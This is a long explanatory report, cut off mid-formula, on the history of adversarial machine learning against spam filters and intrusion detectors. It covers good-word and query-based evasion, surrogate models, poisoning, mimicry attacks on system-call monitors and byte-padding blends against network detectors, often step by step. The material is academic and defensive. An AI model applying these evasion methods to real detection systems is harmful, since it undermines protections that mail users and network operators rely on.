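# How blind spots in machine-learning classifiers were discovered and exploited: from spam filters to malware detectors

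## Classifiers, features and the ways to deceive them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone can deliberately make a learned classifier err, and how its designers can prevent it. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes, such as mail into spam and legitimate messages, photographs by what they show, or files into harmless programs and malware (malicious software, such as viruses). The field grew out of computer security, where spammers and malware authors profit from a classifier's mistakes. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field's first results to work on spam filters in 2004, ten years before similar failures in image-recognition networks brought it wide attention. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

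### How a classifier learns

A classifier works on a list of numbers, called features, extracted from a message, image or program. Each feature measures one property, such as whether a certain word occurs, how bright a certain pixel is, or how often a file calls a certain operating system function. Properties left out of the list have no effect on the classifier's answer. Training uses labelled examples to determine how much each feature counts for or against a class.

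Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter simple enough to follow from start to finish. He began with two piles of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of ordinary mail. His program cut every message into tokens (words, but also fragments of headers and formatting codes), counted how often each token occurred in each pile, and computed from the counts the probability that a message containing the token was spam. "Sexy" came out at 0.99. So, less predictably, did the code for bright red text. When a new message arrived, the program picked the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lay furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combined them:

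P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

If P exceeded 0.9, the message was spam. Taking logarithms turns the products into a sum, in which each token adds a fixed amount of evidence for or against, and the filter compares the total with a threshold. A classifier that adds up weighted features in this way is a linear classifier. (Graham's falls just short of the definition, because it picks a fresh set of fifteen tokens for each message.)

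Geometrically, each feature is an axis, and each possible message is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the classifier's output changes from one class to the other. This boundary is flat for a linear classifier but can bend almost arbitrarily for a neural network.

The boundary's position depends on the examples, so training relies on future inputs resembling past ones. This assumption can fail even without an attacker. Raff and Nicholas (2020) point out in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* that nobody can draw a random sample of all existing programs, and that many researchers took their harmless examples from an installation of Microsoft Windows. Some models trained this way learned to look for the text "Microsoft Windows" and classified any file without it as malware.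 They would do well when tested on files from the same collection but badly on files from elsewhere.

An opponent makes matters worse by changing the inputs in response to the classifier. Raff and Nicholas note that malware drifts faster than ordinary software because its writers keep changing it to avoid detection. Graham had already met a harmless version of the problem when a spam got past his filter because it contained "perl", "python" and a friend's surname, all words typical of his own mail. That spam got through by chance, but an attacker looks for such messages deliberately.

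### A spam message scored by hand

A small numerical example shows how the search might go. In *Wild Patterns*, a lecture on twenty years of the field, Biggio (2025) scores a message that promotes a share and opens with "Start 2007 with a bang!" The filter is linear. Each feature is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if not, and a total above zero means spam.

| Word | Weight | Original message | Altered message |
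|---|---|---|---|
| start | +2 | 1 | 0 |
| bang | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| portfolio | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| winner | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| year | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| university | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| campus | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **+6** | **−1** |

The original message contains the five suspicious words and scores 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = +6, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then respells two of the words as "St4rt" and "b4ng", which people can still read but which aren't on the list, and adds "campus" at the end. The score is now 1 + 1 + 1 − 4 = −1, and the message passes.

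In an evasion attack, the attacker deliberately changes an input so that an already trained classifier gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example, a term that dates only from 2013 and comes from work on image networks.

The misspellings alone bring the total down to +3, and "campus" alone brings it to +2, so either message would still be classed as spam. Adding both "campus" and "university" to the original message would give 6 − 7 = −1 with only two changes, where Biggio's version needs three. Biggio and Roli describe the general rule that early attacks on spam filters followed, which is to alter the words with the largest absolute weights first, so that the message needs few changes and stays readable.

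The rule is a special case of following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the classifier's score fastest. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same at every point. With a curved boundary, it varies from point to point, so an attacker has to recompute it after every step. Biggio and colleagues did this in 2013 to defeat classifiers that many had thought safe.

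### What the attacker knows, and what he can touch

All of this supposes that the spammer can read the weights. An attack with full knowledge of the classifier is a white-box attack. It is often unrealistic, but researchers use it to measure the worst case. In a black-box attack the attacker sees only the classifier's answers. (Much real work falls in between, and NIST calls it gray-box.)

A black-box attacker can still learn about a classifier by querying it. If a spam filter returns its score, the spammer can delete "bang", see the score fall from +6 to +5, and learn that the word's weight is exactly +1. If the filter returns only "spam" or "not spam", he learns nothing until some edit changes the label, so he needs many more queries. According to NIST, recent techniques can evade a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000.

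The spammer can also avoid querying the target filter by training his own on spam and ordinary mail he has collected. This filter is called a surrogate model, and he can read every weight in it because he built it. If "campus" counts strongly toward classifying a message as legitimate in his filter, it may well do so in the target too. An adversarial example made for one model transfers if it also succeeds against another. A message that passes the surrogate by a single point may fail on the target, so a sensible spammer would also add "university" to the altered message, for a total of −4.

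This works better the more alike the two sets of training mail are. Graham wanted each user's filter to be trained on that user's own mail, partly to make it harder for spammers to tune their messages. In his mail, the word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, appeared in many legitimate messages and no spam, so it worked as a kind of password that a surrogate trained on strangers' mail would never have revealed.

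Unlike evasion, which leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, a poisoning attack corrupts the training data so that the classifier learns weights that cause errors. Spam filters are vulnerable because they have to retrain on fresh mail, and anybody can send mail. If a spammer sends enough junk containing the word "campus" and the recipients mark it as spam, the next retraining raises the weight of "campus" from −4 towards zero or beyond, and the filter starts blocking letters from universities. Malware detectors are vulnerable in the same way, since attackers can submit their own files to the services that collect samples, as NIST observes. The distinction between attacks on the training data and attacks on the finished classifier comes from a taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues published in 2006.

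Defenders can also use adversarial training, which means retraining the classifier with correctly labeled adversarial examples added to its training data. This should work very well against disguised spellings such as "St4rt". Graham expected his filter to learn such spellings unaided and to count them as stronger evidence of spam than the plain word, presumably because honest senders do not write that way. "Campus" is harder to defend against because honest senders do use the word, so any weight that stops spammers from hiding behind it also counts against honest senders. NIST reports the same problem for adversarial training in general, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat on clean inputs.

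### False alarms and missed attacks

A classifier of this kind can err in two ways. A false positive is a harmless input that it flags, and a false negative is a harmful input that it lets through. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) reports typical current figures for both, from a test of a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows files. The network missed 245 of 17,211 malware files (1.42%) and raised false alarms on 253 of 13,022 harmless ones (1.94%).

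Those two percentages have different consequences because nearly everything on an ordinary computer is harmless, whereas more than half of the test files were malware. On a machine with 100,000 harmless files, a false positive rate of 1.94% would mean about 1,940 false alarms. Even far lower rates are a problem when attacks are rare. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious packages in PyPI, the public library of Python software. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it raised 2.18 false alarms and 2.48 correct ones a day, so nearly half of its alarms were wrong.

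Graham thought losing a legitimate email was about ten times worse than receiving a spam, and that good filters make such losses more dangerous because people stop checking what the filter has caught. He therefore deliberately biased his filter against blocking legitimate mail by counting every occurrence of a word in that mail twice. He reported that the filter then missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and had no false positives, though these results came from only one person's mail.

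This caution makes evasion easier. Suppose the designer of the toy filter responds to complaints about lost mail by blocking only totals above +3. The two misspellings are then enough by themselves to get the spam through. The same caution makes a detection rate hard to interpret without its false positive rate, which is why Biggio reports the attacks on PDF and Android detectors at a fixed false positive rate of 1%.

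### Why a program is harder to alter than a picture

Malware detectors get their features in two ways. Static analysis examines a program's file without running it. *FDM* (2026), a framework for building such detectors, lists the usual static features: the tables of functions the file imports and exports, its section headers, and any readable text. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated environment, normally a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and records what it does, such as which files it creates and which servers it contacts.

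Static and dynamic analysis both have well-known gaps. To evade static analysis, malware writers use packing, which compresses or encrypts the original program inside a new file that unpacks it when it runs. A detector cannot treat every packed file as malware, because legitimate developers also pack their software to save space or make copying harder. However, Raff and Nicholas cite a large 2020 study in which classifiers could still tell packed malware from packed harmless files, provided that the training data covered the packers in use. Dynamic analysis can detect malware only if it misbehaves while under observation. Malware can check for signs of a virtual machine, for instance by timing certain instructions, and do nothing suspicious if it finds them.

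The type of analysis also determines which changes help an attacker. Biggio and Roli give the example of code that a program contains but never executes, which alters what static analysis measures but has no effect on a detector that monitors behaviour.

The distinction between feature space and problem space matters for nearly every attack on malware detectors. The feature space contains the lists of numbers on which the classifier computes, and the problem space contains the real objects those numbers describe, such as e-mails, files and programs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) writes the step from object to features as a function φ, so that an object z has the features x = φ(z). An attacker who knows the gradient can work out which features x′ would pass as harmless, but then needs a real object z′ that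 has them.

Turning altered features back into a real object is hardly a problem for images. The features are the pixels, any pixel may take any value from 0 to 255, and every list of such values is also an image. If the attacker wants the picture to look unchanged, he can make only changes that people won't notice. For programs, there is generally no way to reverse φ and turn an arbitrary list of features into working software. A change that alters one feature as intended also tends to change others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

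They name four things that an attacker in the problem space has to settle:

- which changes he is able to make at all;
- what the object must still do afterwards;
- whether it would look genuine to a person who inspected it;
- whether the change survives routine processing, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

The second is the hardest for a malware author, whose file is useless if it no longer runs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues only check that both pass the same tests. Attackers often only add material, because deleting part of a program may break it. This restriction makes evasion harder but not impossible. The attack on the toy filter also used only additions, the words "campus" and "university".

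An attack that only alters the list of numbers has therefore not yet produced malware that evades detection. Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning published over six years. Roughly 40 of them dealt with malware, and many of those covered only attacks in the feature space.

### The nine cases

This report covers nine cases, from spam filters in 2004 to a commercial antivirus product in 2019. Each case introduced a new kind of attack or defence, or overturned something researchers had believed, and each has a published record detailed enough to follow step by step. The report begins with spam filters, intrusion detectors and scanners for malicious PDF files, because security researchers worked out the main attacks on them. It then turns to image-recognition networks, in which a separate group found the same weakness in 2013 while trying to understand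 what such networks learn, and covers the dispute over its cause and a defence that failed twice. It ends with detectors of Android and Windows malware, where research combined the two lines of work, and then the commercial antivirus product.

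## Spam filters, 2004–2005

Spammers were attacking learned filters before researchers studied the problem. In *The Spammer's Compendium*, Graham-Cumming (2003) described eleven tricks he had found while reading spam to improve POPFile, his free mail-sorting program. Several hid suspicious words by spacing out the letters ("M O R T G A G E"), replacing letters with digits ("M0RTG4GE"), or splitting the word "millionaire" with a formatting comment that mail programs do not display. One spammer cut a message into vertical strips and laid them side by side in a table, so that a person saw ordinary text but a filter found only fragments of words. Other tricks added innocent words that the recipient would not see, such as white text on a white background. One message hid a long news report about weapons inspections in Iraq inside a bogus formatting tag.

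The hiding tricks interfere with how the filter turns a message into features. When "MORTGAGE" is written with spaces between its letters, a person still reads the word, but the filter counts eight single letters. Graham-Cumming could counter most of these tricks with better parsing. POPFile rejoined the spaced letters, removed the comments and ignored any tag that a browser would ignore.

A filter could often work well without such repairs. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that his still caught over 99.7% of spam. He wrote that spammers could get past a filter like his only by adding good words or using fewer bad ones, and that disguising the bad ones was backfiring. His filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998. The gap would be smaller for most people, because much of his legitimate mail was about spam and so often mentioned Viagra. Adding random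 dictionary words also did little to help spammers, because most of those words had never occurred in his mail and so counted as neutral.

The remaining option was to choose good words carefully. Graham had argued in December 2002 that these would have to be words especially common in one recipient's mail, such as friends' names or work jargon, and that spammers had no way to find out which words those were.

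### One filter trained to beat another

At the Spam Conference at MIT in January 2004, Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on the spam filter POPFile, one of which worked. He describes both in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). In the failed attack, he added random words to a very short spam, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

The second attack used feedback. He sent himself the same spam 10,000 times, each time with a different set of random words and a web bug, an image that the mail program fetches from the sender's server when the recipient opens the message. The fetch tells the sender that the copy arrived. Whenever one did, he trained a second learning filter on the words it contained. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes a BBC report that calls this second filter the "evil" filter. Training it produced a small set of words that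 could get a spam past POPFile. This would later be called a black-box attack with a surrogate model.

The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which puzzled some readers. A contributor to *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a Python mailing list, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott. The words had no effect on anyone else's filter, which supported Graham's claim that good words are personal, but the attack also showed that a spammer can discover them.

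Graham-Cumming himself considered the attack impractical because it took 10,000 messages to learn the words for one person and got no feedback from mail programs that refused to load remote images. But there were easier ways to find good words. In *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported collecting the uncommon words found near his e-mail address on the web. Around 40% of them were "pure ham" to his filter (ham being slang for legitimate mail). They worked less well than the words from the main attack, but a program that harvests addresses could collect them with no extra effort.

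Filter writers called all this "Bayesian poisoning". Most of it was evasion in today's terms, since it left the training data alone.

### Common words against two filters

Later in 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried a middle course between random words and personal ones. They took one short spam advertising spyware-removal software and added between 10 and 400 words to it, drawn either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words with the spammy ones removed. They ran 1,000 versions for each number of words through two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. SpamBayes had trained on 3,000 spams and 3,000 legitimate messages. CRM114 had trained only on the messages from that set that it got wrong, as its documentation recommends.

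CRM114 caught every version, but SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did not. With 50 common words added, SpamBayes labelled 984 of the 1,000 messages "unsure" and the other 16 spam. With 100 common words, it passed 943 as legitimate. Dictionary words were much less effective, and even 400 of them got only 858 messages through. Training SpamBayes on the original spam helped a little, reducing the number that passed with 100 common words from 943 to 735.

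This is hard to reconcile with Graham-Cumming's finding that random words fail. Wittel and Wu suggested that the filters' training mail or scoring rules might explain the difference. CRM114's scores moved further towards spam as they added common words, and they guessed that it had learned to associate certain word sequences with spam. (Graham had noted in 2003 that CRM114 uses phrases as well as single words.) They tested only one spam, so they could not settle either question. Graham-Cumming also reports a complaint that their test messages had hardly any header information, on which real filters rely heavily. Still, the experiment shows that a spammer could beat at least one popular filter without any feedback from it.

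### Spam filtering as a game

Nobody had yet worked out the best possible attack on a filter, or how the filter should respond. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described the problem as a game between two players with opposed interests.

The filter's designer gains or loses a fixed amount, called a utility, for each classification. In the experiments, a correct answer was worth 1, a missed spam −1, and a blocked legitimate message −10, −100 or −1,000. The designer may also lose utility by measuring a feature, though for e-mail that loss is close to zero. The spammer gains 20 when a spam gets through and loses some utility for each change he makes to it. He therefore won't make changes that lose him more than 20 in total, just as a real spammer won't edit a message until it no longer sells anything.

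The filter in the game is naive Bayes, then the standard choice for spam. It is "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the others once the class is known. Under that assumption the evidence adds up, much as in Graham's filter:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

Here x is the message and xᵢ records whether word i occurs in it. Each term of the sum is the log odds of one word, positive if the word is more typical of spam and negative if more typical of legitimate mail. This is a linear classifier, and the utilities determine its threshold. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the filter should label a message as spam only if the odds exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5 to 1, and with a penalty of 1,000, only if they exceed 500.5 to 1.

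Suppose that a spam scores above the threshold by some amount, the gap. The spammer wants the cheapest set of changes that closes it. If changing word i costs cᵢ and lowers the score by gᵢ, he has to solve an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers:

minimise Σᵢ cᵢδᵢ subject to Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ ≥ gap, with each δᵢ equal to 0 or 1

where δᵢ = 1 means that he makes the change. For the toy message about shares, the gap is 6. If the spammer can only add words at a cost of 1 each, the cheapest disguise is "campus" and "university" together, at a cost of 2. In general the problem is as hard as the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact method. Dalvi and colleagues get around this by rounding the log odds to whole numbers, after which a standard technique (dynamic programming) solves it quickly. When every word costs the same to add, it is enough to add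 the most innocent words first.

The designer's reply is cleverer than simply distrusting good words. When a message arrives that looks legitimate, the adversary-aware filter asks which spams the spammer would have turned into exactly this message, and adds up their probabilities:

P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x whose cheapest disguise is x′

The filter adds the probability of the received message, x′, if a spammer would have sent it unaltered, and then compares the total with the probability that an honest sender wrote it. A message that contains "campus" and "university" next to "winner" and "portfolio" becomes suspicious because it would be typical spam without the first two words, while a message from a university still passes.

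Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. With the penalty of 10, the filters missed the following numbers of spams:

| What the spammer does | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
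| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter, and the countermeasure undid almost all the damage. Synonyms were harder to counter. The countermeasure also reduced false alarms, from two to none when the spammer added words. A spammer who can easily disguise a message will not send it undisguised, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate.

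These results depend on generous assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs and utilities, and the spammer knows every weight in the filter. He believes the filter is plain naive Bayes, while the designer correctly expects him to pick the lowest-cost disguise. A spammer who knew of the countermeasure could try adding a few more good words than he needs, so that his message is no longer the lowest-cost disguise of the original spam. Dalvi and colleagues considered looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. They proved that one exists in a simplified version of the game, but finding it would require the exact probability of every possible message, so they let each player make one move.

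They also ran a repeated version of the game, in which the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other. In every round the spammer trains its own naive Bayes filter on the current filter's answers and attacks that one. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes throughout, but its performance kept swinging between two levels. To see why, suppose that the filter counts "campus" as an innocent word and spammers start using it. The next filter learns from mail in which "campus" often occurs in spam, so the word no longer counts as innocent and spammers drop it. The filter after that learns from mail in which spam hardly ever contains "campus", so the word counts as innocent again.

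### Learning the filter by asking it

Real spammers cannot read a filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd, a colleague of Dalvi's at the University of Washington, and Meek of Microsoft Research therefore dropped the assumption of complete information and asked how much a spammer could learn from queries alone. They named this problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE).

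The attacker in an ACRE problem starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and a cost function that assigns a cost to each departure from his ideal spam. He can send the filter any message, but learns only whether it is blocked. He aims to find the lowest-cost message that passes. For this he needs an accurate model only of the decision boundary near his message, not of the whole filter. Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier "ACRE learnable" if some procedure always finds a lowest-cost message in a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It is "ACRE k-learnable" if a procedure with the same limit on queries always finds a passing message that costs at most k times the minimum.

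If the features are continuous, an attacker can work out a linear classifier almost completely by testing messages on it. He changes a blocked message into one that passes, one feature at a time, until the classification flips. The last two versions lie on opposite sides of the boundary and differ in one feature, so he repeatedly halves the difference until he has a message almost exactly on the boundary. From there he changes each other feature in turn and measures how far he can go before the classification flips again, which gives that feature's weight relative to the first. The best attack then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek prove that the result comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum, for any ε the attacker chooses.

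Words are harder because each is either present or absent, so there is no value to halve. Lowd and Meek show that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's output is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. But the spammer doesn't need to know which words can affect the output. He starts from the legitimate message and treats it as a heavily edited version of his spam. He then reduces the number of edits by undoing one, or replacing two with a single new one, whenever the message still passes. In the toy example, "university" can replace both misspellings, "St4rt" and "b4ng", and the total stays at −1.

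When neither move works any more, the message has at most twice as many changes as the best possible one. Suppose instead that the spammer's message has more than 2m changes, while another message gets past the filter with only m changes. The strongest of those m changes must supply at least 1/m of the necessary drop in score. The spammer's two weakest changes together supply less than that, since otherwise some of his changes would be unnecessary. He could therefore swap those two for the strong one, which contradicts the assumption that neither move works.

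In practice the procedure did better than the guarantee. Lowd and Meek ran it 1,000 times against each of two filters trained on real mail. In over half the runs, its disguise needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. But with a vocabulary of 23,000 English words, the procedure took a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against the second filter. Limiting the spammer to the 1,000 most common words cut these medians to 25,000 and 10,000 but made the disguises somewhat longer. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against the other filter, the attack could not start because swapping words in the body of the message did not change the filter's classification.

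### Good words for Hotmail

In what Lowd and Meek call a good word attack, a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail to a spam. A list of words that helps any message past the filter is more useful to the spammer than a perfect disguise for one message. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper from the same year, Lowd and Meek measured how long such a list has to be.

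Lowd and Meek had much more data than earlier studies. They trained on 500,000 messages that volunteer users of Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, had received and labelled as spam or legitimate. About 290,000 features occurred often enough to use. They built two linear classifiers, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, the second now better known as logistic regression. Naive Bayes sets each word's weight by counting how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, whereas maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to volunteers who mislabelled messages or disagreed about what spam is. At this setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than the naive Bayes filter.

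They tried passive attacks first, in which the spammer gets no feedback. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam to both filters. By 2004 most mail was spam, and much of it already contained random words. Common English words helped, but it took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them to disguise a typical spam. The best passive method compared a public collection of ordinary English, such as Reuters news articles from 1987, with a month of spam from a public archive, and picked the words whose frequency in the first was highest relative to the second. This closely resembles the way naive Bayes computes its weights, so the spammer is in effect building a crude surrogate for the filter. With the most suitable collection, 112 words would get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 would do the same for maximum entropy.

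However, the spammer would not know which collection to use. The Reuters articles were the best source against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where the number of words rose from 112 to 735.

They devised two algorithms for the active attacks. Both begin by finding two messages that differ by one word, one that the filter barely blocks and one that it barely passes. The first algorithm, First-N, adds each dictionary word in turn to the barely blocked message. If the message now passes, the word is good. The spammer stops when he has as many good words as he wants.

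First-N finds good words but does not separate the strong ones from the weak. The second algorithm, Best-N, does this by adding a spammy word to the barely blocked message and then testing each good word in it separately. If the message passes, the good word outweighs the spammy one. Repeating this with other spammy words narrows the list to the strongest good words.

| Attack | Words needed against naive Bayes | Queries | Words needed against maximum entropy | Queries |
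|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, best collection | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The table again counts the words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. Nine words add very little to an e-mail. The table also shows that maximum entropy, the more accurate filter, was much weaker than naive Bayes once the spammer could query it. Maximum entropy gave very large weights to a few words. Its strongest good word alone could supply 63% of what a typical spam needed to pass, against 13% for the strongest one in naive Bayes. These words are hard to guess, so maximum entropy held up slightly better against the passive attack, but a spammer with enough queries will find them. Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal this weakness.

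Whether 69,000 queries are too many depends on how much spam the attacker can then deliver. Lowd and Meek reckon that 100,000 would be reasonable for getting 10 million spams past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. Wittel and Wu had made the same point about Graham-Cumming's attack, which would be wasteful against one person but could be worthwhile against a large group with a shared filter.

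### Retraining and its limits

Graham-Cumming thought it was trivial to stop active attacks by blocking the web bugs and error messages that give spammers feedback. This works for a private mailbox, but it is much less convincing for a public webmail service, where a spammer can open an account, send it test messages and see which ones arrive.

Lowd and Meek considered two other defences and rejected both. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but spammers could hide their good words in real paragraphs from the web. It could also give wrong answers at random, but spammers would repeat each query and average the results, and honest users would have to put up with the extra errors.

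Retraining did work. In a preliminary test, Lowd and Meek disguised spams by adding up to 100 words to each, drawn from lists of 1,000 good words. Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam when the words came from the First-N list and 87% less when they came from the Best-N list. Maximum entropy blocked over 99% less with either list. Lowd and Meek then added 5,000 messages to the training data, disguising the spams among them in the same way, and duplicated these messages to give them extra weight. The retrained filters blocked practically as much spam as the originals had before any attack, and in most cases slightly more. This technique became commonly known as adversarial training some years later.

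The test did not include a spammer who queries the retrained filter for a new list. Lowd and Meek assume "(and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. The swings in Dalvi's repeated game suggest that old words may also become useful again once spammers have stopped using them. Zdziarski recalled in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (2008) that he and most other filter authors had expected learning filters to spare them a cat-and-mouse game with spammers, and complained that they had ended up in one anyway. Frequent retraining also exposes a filter to poisoning, as later experiments on SpamBayes showed.

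### Spreading the weight

A designer can try to make a filter harder to beat by keeping any word from having a large weight. In the toy filter, "campus" and "university" together outweigh all five suspicious words. If no innocent word had a weight below −1, the spammer would have to add six words instead of two.

Lowd and Meek had already tried something similar, retraining the maximum entropy filter with a setting that penalises large weights more heavily. Every good word attack then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. They expected a stronger penalty to make it more robust but less accurate on ordinary mail.

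Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, considered this sort of penalty too blunt, since it spreads weight over all features without regard to the task. They proposed training the classifier against an imaginary opponent who may delete any K features from each example and always picks the ones whose loss hurts most. Their starting point was the support vector machine, a classifier that tries to leave as wide a margin as possible between its boundary and the training examples. For an example x with label y (+1 for spam, −1 for legitimate mail) and a list of weights w, they replaced the usual training error with

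max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s)

where s is the combined contribution of the K features that do most to put the example on the correct side. With K = 2, the toy spam would have to clear the threshold, with some margin, on the +3 that remains after its two strongest words are gone. A classifier can achieve this only if its evidence does not rest on one or two words. Finding the best weights remains a tractable problem, but a bigger one than for an ordinary support vector machine.

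They tested the method on two collections of about 5,000 e-mails, training on only 50 messages at a time and deleting up to 50 features from the test messages. On a public collection with 57 features, the new classifier made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine, even when no features were deleted. On mail from one author's mailbox, it did better up to about 20 deletions, after which both classifiers were useless. With such small training sets, some of the advantage may come from less overfitting (learning accidents of the training examples) rather than from resistance to an opponent. The method is also designed for attacks that remove words, for example by misspelling them, whereas the attacks that had most damaged the Hotmail filters added words.

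In *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, Kolcz and Teo (2009) returned to the more general approach of keeping the weights as even as possible. An attacker then has to change more features to get the same effect, whether he adds words or removes them. Researchers later used the same idea to protect detectors of malicious Android apps.

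## Intrusion detectors and poisoned training data, 2002–2012

A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and legitimate mail. An intrusion detection system watches a computer or a network for break-ins, and its designer often has good examples only of normal activity, because the next break-in may be of a kind nobody has seen. One solution is anomaly detection, in which the program learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. Two years before the first papers on attacking spam filters, two researchers at Berkeley showed that a break-in can look normal to such a program.

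### Break-ins disguised as routine

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, examined an intrusion detector designed by Stephanie Forrest and colleagues. A program can do little harm to the rest of a computer without system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program. During training, the detector records a program's calls and stores every run of six consecutive calls in a database. Later it counts mismatches, which are runs missing from the database. A mail program that writes to a file and then immediately starts listening for network connections would produce several. One version of the detector, pH, also slows the program down, doubling the delay for each mismatch among the last 128 calls.

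Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works and can guess most of the database, because a given program behaves much the same on different machines. They also assumed that he can take over a program without raising an alarm, which is realistic because exploiting a typical bug involves no system calls. He then has to do his damage using only runs of six system calls that are in the database.

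Two gaps in the detector's design helped an attacker. The detector recorded the name of each call but not its arguments, so opening a harmless library file and opening the password file left the same record. It also ignored whether a call succeeded. The attacker could therefore turn almost any call into a "no-op", which has no effect, by giving it an invalid argument, such as the name of a file that does not exist. Like good words added to a spam message, no-ops change what the detector measures and leave the attack intact.

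The attacker still has to find the right no-ops, and Wagner and Soto turned this into a search that a computer can do. Let A be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm, and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. If the attack needs the calls M₁ to Mₙ in that order, M contains every sequence of the form

N\* M₁ N\* M₂ N\* … N\* Mₙ N\*

where N\* stands for any number of no-ops, including none. A mimicry attack exists exactly when A and M have a sequence in common. Whether the detector accepts the next call depends only on the five calls before it, so A has a simple structure too, and standard methods can search for a common sequence efficiently. In the experiments a search took less than a second.

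Wagner and Soto tried this on a published attack against an FTP server, a program for transferring files. They trained pH on hundreds of downloads over two days and confirmed that it caught the original attack. Their first search failed because three of the necessary calls, including the one that starts a command shell, could not appear in any sequence pH accepted. They then changed the attack's goal from opening a shell to adding an administrator account to the password file, which took eight calls. Their search program found a way to spread these through a sequence of more than 130 calls with no mismatches.

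Wagner and Soto checked that sequence against the database with a stricter program than pH, but never built it into a working attack. They tested only one attack on one server, and chose pH mainly because they could not get the full source code of any other detector. They said themselves that their work showed that a risk existed but not how large it was. They advised designers to record arguments and error codes and to keep the database of normal behaviour small. According to *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006), by Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, newer detectors also checked the chain of functions from which each system call came, and in 2005 Kruegel and colleagues published a mimicry attack that could evade most detectors based on system calls.

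### Blending into network traffic

Fogla and colleagues extended the idea from system calls to network traffic. They studied worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves. Many worms were already polymorphic, meaning that each copy encrypts its code differently, so a scanner has no fixed string of bytes to look for. But the encrypted code is conspicuous because it contains bytes of every kind, while web requests consist mostly of printable characters.

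PAYL, an intrusion detector by Wang and Stolfo, recorded how often each byte value occurred in normal packets of each length and how much that frequency varied. It scored a new packet by how far its byte frequencies were from the averages for its length, giving less weight to bytes whose frequency normally varied a lot.

The attacker already controls a computer that exchanges traffic with the target. He collects some normal packets and uses PAYL's method to compute a profile from them, which gives him a surrogate for the detector. He then encodes the worm with a substitution table that replaces the most frequent byte of the attack code with the most frequent byte of normal traffic, the second most frequent with the second most frequent, and so on. Finally, he adds padding until the frequencies match.

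Padding can only add bytes, so the most overused byte determines how much he needs. If f(x) is the frequency of byte x in normal traffic and f̂(x) its frequency in the encoded attack, then

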